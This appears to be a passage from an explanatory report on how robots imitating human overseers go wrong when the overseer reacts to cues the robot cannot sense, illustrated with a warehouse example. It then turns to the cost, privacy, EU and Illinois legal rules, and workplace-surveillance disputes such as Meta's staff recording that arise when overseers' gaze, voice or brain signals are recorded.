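Gaze masks and explanations change how an agent uses its input, but they add nothing to it. Suppose the warehouse robot approaches a corner twice and its camera captures the same image both times, but a forklift horn sounds only the second time. A network that gets only the image will produce the same output both times, whichever part of the image it weights most. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, point out more generally that if a teacher acts differently in two situations that are identical to the student, no amount of training can reduce the student's imitation error to zero.

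The proposition that Banayeeanzade and colleagues proved for GABRIL doesn't cover this case either, because it requires gaze to be a function of what the agent observes.

Knowing that the cue was a horn still helps the engineers correct their analysis of the log and decide what to change.

### When a learner can do without the cue

A hidden cue doesn't always prevent imitation. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022; first published in 2020) gives the exact conditions under which it does. An unobserved confounder is a factor missing from the data that affects both the expert's action and the outcome.

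Their main example uses drone videos of highway traffic. The drone records the cars' positions and speeds, but from above it can't see a car's tail light, which the driver behind reacts to. In the causal diagram for this example, the tail light affects both the driver's acceleration and the outcome (how well the driver does), and the acceleration also affects the outcome. Positions and speeds affect all three.

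One can test whether imitation is possible by deleting the arrow from the action to the outcome in the diagram, then looking for variables the learner can observe that, once held fixed, leave no other connection between the two. If such variables exist, a learner that copies the expert's action given their values will do as well as the expert. If they don't, nobody can in general guarantee equal performance from the diagram and the logged observations.

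The highway example fails the test, because the path

acceleration ← tail light → outcome

remains, and the learner can't hold the tail light fixed. In a simple version with yes-or-no variables, the expert always succeeds, while a learner that copies the recorded behaviour perfectly succeeds half the time. If the tail light affected the driver but not the outcome, the positions and speeds would be enough. So a hidden cue may be harmless if it has no bearing on the result, as when an overseer pauses a robot in a safe place to take a phone call.

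In the warehouse, the remaining path is

stop ← horn ← forklift → collision.

The sign isn't on this path, so holding it fixed doesn't help. The robot would have to observe either the horn or the forklift.

The agent might not need a microphone if it had a camera that could see round the warehouse corner. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives the example of a driver who reacts to other cars' horns. A learner with cameras facing forwards, backwards and sideways can match the driver without hearing the horns, because they depend only on cars that the cameras can see. Without the side cameras, it succeeds half the time whatever policy it uses.

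Kumor and colleagues also extended the test to series of actions. Checking each action separately isn't enough, because an early action may depend on a hidden factor that still matters later. But a well-chosen later action can sometimes make an earlier mistake irrelevant.

*Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) extends the theory to factors that are unconnected only in certain contexts. For example, a horn might matter only on shifts when forklifts are running.

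Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate factors that only the expert knows from noise that nobody knows. In their airline pricing example, the experts know about seasonal demand but not about the fluctuating operating costs that also affect the recorded prices. A learner can infer something about demand from past prices. Exact imitation is impossible in their setting, so they aim for the expert's average action given everything recorded so far. This requires the noise to be additive in the action and to fade after a known number of steps. Similarly, a warehouse robot that had just passed several forklifts could infer that another was likely, but not whether one was around the next corner.

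The most recent of these extensions, *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, covers tasks with a thousand or more steps. In the smaller of its two mazes for an ant-like robot, two methods that left out the misleading compass succeeded in 91% and 84% of attempts, and the expert in 88%. Four ordinary methods that used the compass never succeeded after the wind changed. They had scored about as well as the versions without the compass under the original wind, so testing only in those conditions would not have exposed the problem.

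All this assumes that engineers know which arrows to draw in the diagram. A recorded cue can reveal one they missed. For example, they might never think to include horns until an overseer mentions one.

### Correcting the warehouse analysis

Suppose the overseer wears a microphone that records every horn during the 1,000 approaches. The overseer stopped the robot only for horns, so the sign's apparent effect falls from 37.5 percentage points (40% minus 2.5%) to zero once we hold horns fixed.

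If the microphone misses 20% of the horns at random, 20 of the stops end up among the approaches with no recorded horn. The sign was in view for 16 of them:

| No horn recorded | Approaches | Stops | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign in view | 120 + 16 = 136 | 16 | 11.8% |
| No sign | 780 + 4 = 784 | 4 | 0.5% |

The sign still seems to matter in this group, which makes up 92% of all approaches. It makes no difference in the other 8%, where the microphone caught the horn and the robot always stopped. Weighting the two groups by size gives

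0.92 × (16/136 − 4/784) + 0.08 × 0 ≈ 0.104,

or about 10.4 percentage points. An imperfect record has removed almost three-quarters of the false effect. If the microphone missed 10% of horns, 5.5 points would remain, and if it missed half, 22.5 would.

Correcting for a cause with an imperfect record usually brings the figure closer to the truth. *On the Monotonicity of a Nondifferentially Mismeasured Binary Confounder* (Peña, 2020) proves that the corrected figure lies between the uncorrected one and the truth under two conditions. First, given whether a horn sounded, errors in the record must be unrelated to the sign and to the stops. Second, recorded horns must go with more stops both when a sign is in view and when it isn't, or with fewer in both cases. Engineers can check the second condition in the log. In 10,000 randomly generated examples, many of which broke that condition, the corrected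 figure lay between the uncorrected one and the truth 94% of the time, though it was typically closer to the uncorrected one. *A general condition for bias attenuation by a nondifferentially mismeasured confounder* (Zhang and Lee, 2024) proves a similar result for causes that vary by degree, such as the loudness of a horn.

The remaining error can still mislead. *Considerations related to vaping as a possible gateway into cigarette smoking* cites several statistical papers on this problem, in which a well-measured variable looks like the cause of an effect because the real cause was measured badly. One of them found that an error rate of 10% can be enough to prevent adequate correction. A camera captures signs almost perfectly, so a sign is the kind of variable that can be mistaken for the cause. Collecting more data wouldn't remove the 10.4 points.

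### When overseers explain only their stops

The correction works because the microphone ran during all 1,000 approaches. An overseer's stated reasons, however, usually cover only the stops. If the overseer writes "horn" after each of the 100 stops and nothing at other times, the horn column in the log is a copy of the stop column. After correcting for that column, the analysis would find no effect of the sign, even if the overseer had been reacting to signs and sincerely wrote "horn" every time.

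Neither Peña's result nor Zhang and Lee's applies to records like this, whose errors depend on whether the overseer stopped the robot. Epidemiologists call such errors differential misclassification. The *Draft for internal testing Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence*, written for the EU's food safety agency (EFSA), distinguishes them from errors that are equally likely in every group.

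Recording reasons only at stops also makes a genuine cue look too reliable. Suppose horns had sounded on 160 approaches, and the overseer ignored 60 of them because the forklift was far away. The notes would show 100 horns and 100 stops, although the true rate of stopping for a horn was 62.5%. A robot that learned from these notes to stop for every horn would make 60 needless stops over the same approaches.

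Engineers could ask the overseer about a random sample of the approaches where nothing happened. If they asked about 90 of the 900, they would expect to find about six horns, which would scale up to about 60 across all 900. The estimate would be rough, since four or eight horns would also be quite likely, but it would show that horns don't always lead to stops. A microphone that runs all the time is better, because the overseer may not remember an uneventful approach well.

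Gaze recordings avoid this problem because eye trackers run all the time too, but they would not show when a horn had sounded.

### Dropping or down-weighting the samples

The simplest use of a recorded cue is to remove the samples that the robot can't learn from. This takes almost no work and prevents the robot from attributing the horn stops to signs. In the warehouse, however, it also removes all 100 stops. The remaining log contains only 900 approaches at which the right action was to carry on, so the robot learns never to stop. It would score 100% on that log but fail to stop whenever a horn sounded, and the engineers would have deleted the only evidence that the corners are dangerous.

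If the record misses 20% of horns, dropping the recorded horn stops leaves 20 stops. These are 23 times as common with a sign as without one, compared with 16 times in the full log. If the designers count a missed stop as ten times as bad as a needless one, the robot will still stop at every sign.

Down-weighting has a similar effect. Giving each horn stop half its normal weight lowers the learned probability of stopping from 40% to 25% at a sign and from 2.5% to 1.3% elsewhere. The robot stops less often overall, but the ratio between its probability of stopping at a sign and elsewhere increases.

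*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) offers a safer version, in which the student learns by practice what it cannot learn from the expert. In one example, only the expert knows which of three doors hides a reward of 2. The other two each carry a penalty of 2. A fourth door pays 1 but needs a code the student can find only by trial and error. A student that imitates the expert picks one of the three doors at random and loses two-thirds of a point on average, so it would do better to stop imitating and work out the code.

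Their method minimises

w × imitation loss + (1 − w) × reward-based loss.

The weight w is high where a second network can reproduce the expert's action from the student's observations alone, and low where it can't. An engineer with a reliable record of horns could directly lower w for the stops they prompted. But the robot then needs a reward and somewhere safe to practise, such as a simulator with forklifts that appear from blind corners.

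*Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) describes a related method that reduces the influence of demonstrations a robot physically can't perform. Doing so is less risky than leaving out a danger that the robot can't detect.

If the recorded cue is wrong, engineers may discard good samples. An overseer might stop the robot for a person in plain view but mention a horn, and the engineers would then delete a useful sample. They should at least keep the removed stops in a separate file, with their locations, and use them to test the finished robot.

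### Adding a sensor

A microphone on the robot addresses the problem directly by adding the true cue to the input. But it has to work in a noisy building, distinguish a nearby horn from one three aisles away, and be installed on every robot in the fleet. The old log contains no robot audio, so engineers would need to collect new data or add the overseer's recordings to the log. Those recordings may differ from what the robot's own microphone would pick up.

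More input can also make imitation worse. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim tested this with a variation on the highway example in which the tail light no longer affected the outcome directly. For a learner that used the speed of the car in front, the gap between its results and the expert's was 0.002. For a learner that also used the braking of a car to the left, which was connected to the outcome through the weather, the gap was 0.29. Engineers therefore need to check what else a new microphone picks up. If a warning beep sounds whenever the robot stops, for example, the robot could learn to stop when it hears the beep, much as de Haan's network braked when the dashboard light was on.

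Recording the wrong cue mainly wastes money. If the recorded cue was the horn but overseers had been reacting to the forklifts' blue warning lights, microphones for the whole fleet would be a poor purchase. A trial on one robot would probably reveal the mistake, because some stops would happen without a horn.

### Using the cue only in training

Engineers can also treat the horn as privileged information, which the robot has during training but not in use. Prabhakar and colleagues describe two main ways to do this. One is distillation, in which a student model without the information is trained on the judgements of a teacher model that has it. The other is to treat the information as an unknown and infer it when the robot is in use.

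Suppose the engineers train a network on both camera images and horns. It correctly learns to stop when a horn sounds and to ignore signs, but the deployed robot cannot sense the horn, so the engineers must supply that input. If they set it to "no horn", the robot never stops. If they use the average rate, it stops at random on one approach in ten. If they have the network infer the horn from the image, it estimates a 40% chance of a horn at a sign and 2.5% elsewhere, the same estimates it would have made without the horn data.

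A distilled student fares no better, because the best it can do is copy the teacher's behaviour averaged over everything the student can't observe. The same limit appears in language models. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model given a reference solution recovered from 77% of its failed partial answers, compared with 37% without it. Training the model to respond without the solution as it would with it can't fully close that gap, and may make the model less certain of its answers.

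Horn data can still help the robot learn from other stops. If overseers also stop it for fallen boxes, labelling the horn stops makes the remaining stops easier to explain, so the robot may learn about boxes from fewer examples. Mislabelling a stop for a fallen box as a horn stop has the opposite effect, because the network can then account for the stop without using the box.

Mammadov and colleagues instead restrict what the teacher can use. Their method, RAIL, converts the teacher's and the student's observations of the same moment into two sets of numbers. It trains this conversion so that the two sets match each other but differ from those of other moments, which should keep what both can observe and discard the rest. The teacher then learns by trial and error using only these numbers. The reward doesn't influence how the system forms them, because that would bring back information that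 only the teacher has.

In the warehouse, a teacher trained this way would lose access to the horn and have to find a safe way past the corners without it. That's a better goal than imitating someone who can hear, but it requires many practice runs and a simulated teacher, since engineers can't retrain a human overseer this way.

### Slowing down or asking

An overseer who can hear forklifts has no reason to creep up to a corner and look round it, so the log contains no examples of a robot doing so. Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues point out in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) that experts who can observe everything never demonstrate how to gather information. Their method infers the expert's goal from the demonstrations and an assumption about how undesirable exploring is. The agent can then explore when it lacks information that the expert had. Ordinary imitation did not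 produce this behaviour in their experiments.

The equivalent for the warehouse robot might be to slow down at corners until its camera can see along the next aisle. If this takes five seconds, slowing at every sign adds about 17 minutes per 1,000 approaches and covers 80 of the 100 horns. Slowing at the end of every aisle covers all 100 but adds 83 minutes. The sign is a useful hint that a forklift may be near, even though it isn't why the overseer stopped the robot. The hint fails if the warehouse moves its signs, so engineers should mark the corners on the robot's map instead. Slowing down helps only if the robot can detect a forklift and stop in time.

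The robot could ask the overseer whether the way is clear, which would use the person's hearing instead of a new sensor. But asking at every sign would take 200 questions per 1,000 approaches, twice the number of stops the overseer makes now, and the robot would still miss the 20 horns that sound where there is no sign. It would also have to wait for each answer, and an overseer busy with another robot may not reply.

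If the recorded cue is wrong, the robot wastes time at corners and the real danger remains. For example, the overseer may have been stopping it for people who step out halfway along an aisle, where it still drives at full speed. Engineers should keep an overseer with a stop button in place while they test the new behaviour. If the robot slows at every corner and the overseer still stops it just as often, the engineers should look for another cue or check whether the robot is slowing enough.

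## Cost, privacy and surveillance at work

Recording what overseers react to takes equipment and staff time. It also takes the overseers' cooperation, because the same recordings can show when they were tired, distracted or slow.

### Equipment, labour and lost data

The studies that recorded gaze, speech and brain signals had quite different costs:

| Signal and study | Equipment | Preparation | Manual work | Data lost |
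|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze on a screen (Pani and colleagues) | Laboratory eye tracker | Five-point calibration before each participant's shift | None to place gaze in the displayed image | 21% and 29% of gaze points for the two wrist cameras |
| Gaze with glasses or a headset (Ishida and colleagues) | Wearable eye trackers | Practice with each device | About six hours per participant | Not reported |
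| Voice notes (Schwager and colleagues) | A phone in each car | Briefing and a short test drive | Labels for 3,335 takeovers | 9 of 26 participants |
| EEG (Zhuang and colleagues) | Electrode cap | Fitting the cap | Not reported | 12 of 32 participants |

Pani and colleagues used a precise laboratory eye tracker, while Banayeeanzade and colleagues used a smaller one that sits under an ordinary monitor. Neither team gives a price, but laboratory trackers can cost tens of thousands of dollars and the smaller kind a few thousand. Calibration adds little to these costs. Pani and colleagues recorded 12,000 demonstrations of about 30 seconds each, which comes to about 100 hours, or about five hours per participant.

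Wearable trackers can create much more work. Eye-tracking glasses film the scene from the wearer's head, so objects shift in the video whenever the head turns. Ishida and colleagues manually marked the positions of the objects and the hand or gripper. This took six hours per participant, or about 96 hours for 16 people, though no participant's session lasted more than three hours. An object detector could probably do much of that now. Overseers who walk around a warehouse would need wearable trackers, which Pani and colleagues describe as potentially intrusive and prone to losing their calibration.

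Voice notes need almost no equipment, but they take up the speaker's time. The drivers studied by Schwager and colleagues took over so often that ten-second notes would have filled a tenth of their driving time. If each label took a minute, the researchers spent about 56 hours on labelling. Some of the lost data was due to faulty data loggers rather than the notes. The EEG study lost data to motion sickness and low engagement, so its losses are little evidence of how well the electrodes worked.

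The work of collecting voice notes depends on the number of stops, while for gaze data it depends on the hours recorded. In the warehouse example, ten-second notes for 100 stops would take about 17 minutes, but an eye tracker would have to run during all 1,000 approaches.

Recording only some shifts would reduce this cost. GABRIL performed reasonably well with 20% of the gaze data in two Atari games. If the same held for overseers, a warehouse could record one shift in five, or only people who volunteered. It would then have no gaze data for stops on the other shifts, so partial recording would suit engineers training a robot better than those trying to explain a particular stop.

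### What the recordings reveal

Gaze data can identify people. In *A Privacy-Preserving Approach to Streaming Eye-Tracking Data* (2021), Brendan David-John and colleagues correctly identified people up to 85% of the time from their eye movements as they looked at scenes in virtual reality. An employer already knows who its overseers are, so the main risk comes when it shares the data. A robot company that received "anonymous" gaze files could match them to any named recordings it had of the same people.

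Gaze also shows what interests someone, and eye trackers that film the eyelids can detect drowsiness. A review by Jacob Kröger and colleagues (2020) lists many other things researchers have tried to infer from eye tracking, including age, personality, drug use and mental illness. These inferences vary widely in accuracy, and a result from a controlled laboratory task may not apply to someone watching robots.

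Voice recordings can reveal information about a person's health as well as their identity. In 2012, Athanasios Tsanas and colleagues used 263 recordings of 43 people holding a vowel sound to distinguish people with Parkinson's disease from healthy people with almost 99% accuracy. That figure probably overstates what an employer could learn from an overseer's spoken explanation, because a held vowel is unlike ordinary speech. Each person also made several recordings, so the software may partly have recognised individual speakers. A microphone that runs all shift also records private conversations, including those of colleagues who never agreed to take part.

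EEG can reveal that a person recognizes an image. Ivan Martinovic and colleagues (2012) showed people images such as bank cards and digits while a consumer headset recorded their brain responses. The responses reduced the uncertainty about private facts, such as a person's bank, by about 15% to 40% compared with guessing. This is much more limited than reading thoughts, and the researchers chose the images to provoke a response. An employer that controls what appears on an overseer's screen could also choose images for this purpose.

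### Adding noise or deleting the originals

David-John and colleagues also tested ways to hide identity, such as adding random noise to gaze points or passing on fewer of them. These methods reduced the identification rate to as little as 30% and added less than 1.5 degrees of error to software's predictions of where people would look. At 10 metres, 1.5 degrees is about 26 centimetres, enough to hide which of two neighbouring boxes an overseer had looked at.

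Another option is to convert gaze into something less personal, such as "looked at the forklift for 0.4 seconds", and delete the raw recording. This removes most of the fine eye movements that can identify someone. But Pani and colleagues kept their raw gaze data so that they could redo the transfer between camera views when better methods appeared, without collecting new demonstrations. A warehouse that deleted its raw recordings could not go back and correct mistakes in the conversion.

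Engineers could transcribe a voice note and delete the audio, which would protect the speaker's voice but also remove any horn in the background. They could keep only the times when an EEG detector found a response, but then they could not retrain the detector on the old recordings.

None of these measures hides a lapse in attention. A record that an overseer looked at a phone for 40 seconds is still damaging after the software has removed all data on how their eyes moved.

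### European rules on emotions, biometrics and consent

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited the use of AI to infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, but the law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to the ban or its exception.

The Act's introductory text counts surprise, anger and satisfaction as emotions, but not physical states such as pain or fatigue. It excludes systems that detect tiredness in professional drivers to prevent accidents. So the ban probably doesn't cover a camera that warns a sleepy overseer, but it probably does cover software that labels an overseer "frustrated" from their face, unless the safety exception applies.

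It is less clear whether reading brain signals counts as inferring emotion. A detector that marks when an overseer noticed an error does not obviously infer an emotion, but a system that reports "the overseer was surprised" might. An employer could argue that it needs the signal to make robots safer, but guidelines the European Commission published in 2025 limit the safety exception to protecting life and health, and exclude general monitoring of stress at work. It isn't clear that training a future robot would qualify.

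The Act also classes AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight and record-keeping. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, the 2026 changes delayed these duties by 16 months, to December 2027. An employer that uses gaze recordings only to train robots may avoid this category, but one that also uses them to rate its overseers probably will not.

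The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to gaze, voice and brain recordings if they relate to an identifiable person. It gives extra protection to health data and to biometric data used to identify someone. Gaze data that shows only where an overseer looked is ordinary personal data, but the stricter rules could apply if the employer used it to identify the overseer or detect an illness.

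A signed consent form from overseers may not be enough, because the GDPR requires consent to be freely given. The European Data Protection Board, the body of national regulators, said in 2020 that employers should not rely on consent for most processing at work, since employees may fear the consequences of refusing. The Board allows exceptions where refusal has no adverse effect at all. Employers usually need another legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that outweighs the intrusion, and extra grounds for health or biometric data. The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, so employers should check the current text before recording.

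### Illinois and driver-facing cameras

Under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, a company must tell people in writing what it is collecting and why, and get a written release, before it collects a fingerprint, voiceprint, retina or iris scan, or a scan of hand or face geometry. Unlike European regulators, Illinois explicitly lets an employer make the release a condition of the job. The company must also publish a schedule under which it will destroy the data no later than three years after its last contact with the person.

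The Act does not list eye movements or EEG, and an ordinary voice recording is not a voiceprint unless someone extracts one. The Act could still cover an eye tracker that scans the iris or maps the face to find the eyes.

In *Karling v. Samsara* (2022), a truck driver alleged that a safety camera facing him in the cab had scanned the geometry of his face without the consent the Act requires. A federal court in Illinois refused to dismiss the case. The decision showed that a company can't assume a safety camera is exempt from the Act, though it did not establish that the allegations were true.

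People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Illinois amended the Act in 2024 so that repeated collection from the same person by the same method counts as one violation. Before then, each scan could have counted separately. A warehouse that recklessly scanned 20 overseers without a release could now owe up to $100,000 in damages for that violation, however many shifts it recorded.

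### Meta's recording of its staff

In April 2026, Meta told US staff that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, along with occasional images of their screens, to train its AI models (Khaleej Times, *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data*, 2026). Meta said the models needed examples of how people use computers, including simple actions such as using drop-down menus.

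Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a memo in which Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, describes a future where agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them. If that happens, recordings of employees will increasingly be recordings of overseers.

Meta's staff could not at first opt out of having their activity recorded. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that more than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme. They worried that it would capture passwords and immigration documents, and some feared that it would train their replacements. In June, Meta let staff pause recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Toohey's *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (2026) reports that they could also ask for an exemption.

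Later that month, Meta suspended the programme after an engineer found that employees across the company could access the recorded data, including private conversations. It was still suspended in September, and Meta said participation would be optional if it resumed. Meta has not said whether it trained any models on the data, so the public doesn't know what the company gained from collecting it.

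Meta had assured staff that it would not use the data for anything else. In July, 26 employees sued, alleging that the company had used AI and keystroke monitoring to choose people for lay-offs, and had targeted workers who took medical or parental leave (Mion, 2026, *Meta employees sue on allegations company used AI to target workers*). Meta replied that people make its workforce decisions (Tilo, 2026, *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*). A judge indicated that he would not immediately block most of the lay-offs (Law360, *Meta Staffers Fight Uphill To Block Allegedly AI-Targeted Cuts*). The allegations remain unproven, but they illustrate why a promise about how data will be used may not reassure employees who can't check it.

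Similar disputes have arisen elsewhere. Factory workers in India have resisted head cameras that would record their work to train robots, according to *Indian Workers Are Resisting Efforts to Train Their AI Robot Replacements* (Yadav, 2026). *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America union, discusses training AI to automate jobs as one of several risks. Euronews' *Why should Big Tech see your tasks?* (October 2026) covered accusations that Scale AI, which supplies training data, had spied on the people who produce it.

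### Safety records and records of lapses

Employers have good reasons to record overseers. The investigation of the Tempe crash relied on video of the operator. Recording can also prevent accidents. Jeffrey Hickman and Richard Hanowski (2011) studied two trucking companies that used in-cab video to coach drivers after risky events. The rate of these events fell by more than a third at one company and by about half at the other, though the coaching may have mattered more than the cameras.

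However, police also used the Tempe video in their case against the operator. An overseer who knows about that case could reasonably see an eye tracker as a way to collect evidence against them. In the warehouse, a file meant to show which cue prompted each of 100 stops would also show every horn the overseer missed and where they were looking at the time.

Employers can now build "dossiers" to punish workers or try to predict their behaviour, according to Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that supports workers (Bussewitz, 2026, *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways*). She said the workers with the least bargaining power tend to face the most intrusive methods first. People hired on short contracts to oversee robots may well be in that position.

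Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples covering over 23,000 workers and found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance, though it increased stress. Workers had better attitudes towards monitoring when it was transparent and less invasive. An employer that mainly wants training data therefore has little to lose by barring managers from using the data to discipline workers. It would need to enforce that with access controls as well as a written policy, given what happened at Meta.

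### Behaving differently when recorded

Recording overseers' gaze may change where they look. In *Eyes Wide Shut* (2011), Evan Risko and Alan Kingstone left people in a room with a revealing swimsuit calendar. People wearing an eye tracker were less likely to look at it. An overseer might similarly avoid looking at a phone or a colleague, so the gaze record would show fewer distractions than an ordinary shift.

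This effect may fade quickly. Eleni Nasiopoulos and colleagues (2015) found that it disappeared within ten minutes of someone putting on a tracker, but came back when the researchers drew attention to the device. Calibrating the tracker at the start of a shift would remind overseers of it, and asking them to explain each stop could too. Both experiments tested whether people looked at embarrassing things, so they don't show that wearing a tracker would make people look less at a forklift.

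People may also change what they say. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock, found that people who must justify a decision they have already made tend to defend it, and that people who know their audience's view often shift towards it. An overseer who stopped a robot out of vague unease may say "I heard a horn" because a supervisor will accept it. The overseer may know that this reason is false, so it need not be confabulation. Storing the notes where supervisors can't hear them should help.

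Recording could encourage or discourage interventions. Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) had people work with an automated aid in a simulated flight task. Those who expected to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems and followed fewer of the aid's mistakes. Recording might therefore make overseers more alert. But if overseers must explain every stop, some may let minor problems pass to avoid the trouble.

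Others may stop the robot too often. Suppose the warehouse disciplines overseers for missing a danger but never for a needless stop. If they respond by stopping the robot on 5% of the 900 approaches without a horn, they add 45 needless stops to the log. Nearly a third of all stops would then have happened without a horn, giving the learner more chances to attribute a stop to the wrong feature.

Engineers can check whether recording changes how often overseers intervene, because the log already contains interventions from before the recording began. They could introduce eye trackers or voice notes to different teams in different weeks and compare how often each team stops the robot before and after. A rise from 100 to 145 stops per 1,000 approaches would be too large to attribute to chance. If the rate returned to normal after a few shifts, engineers could leave those shifts out of the training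 data. If it stayed high, they would need to find out whether the overseers were catching more real dangers or protecting themselves.
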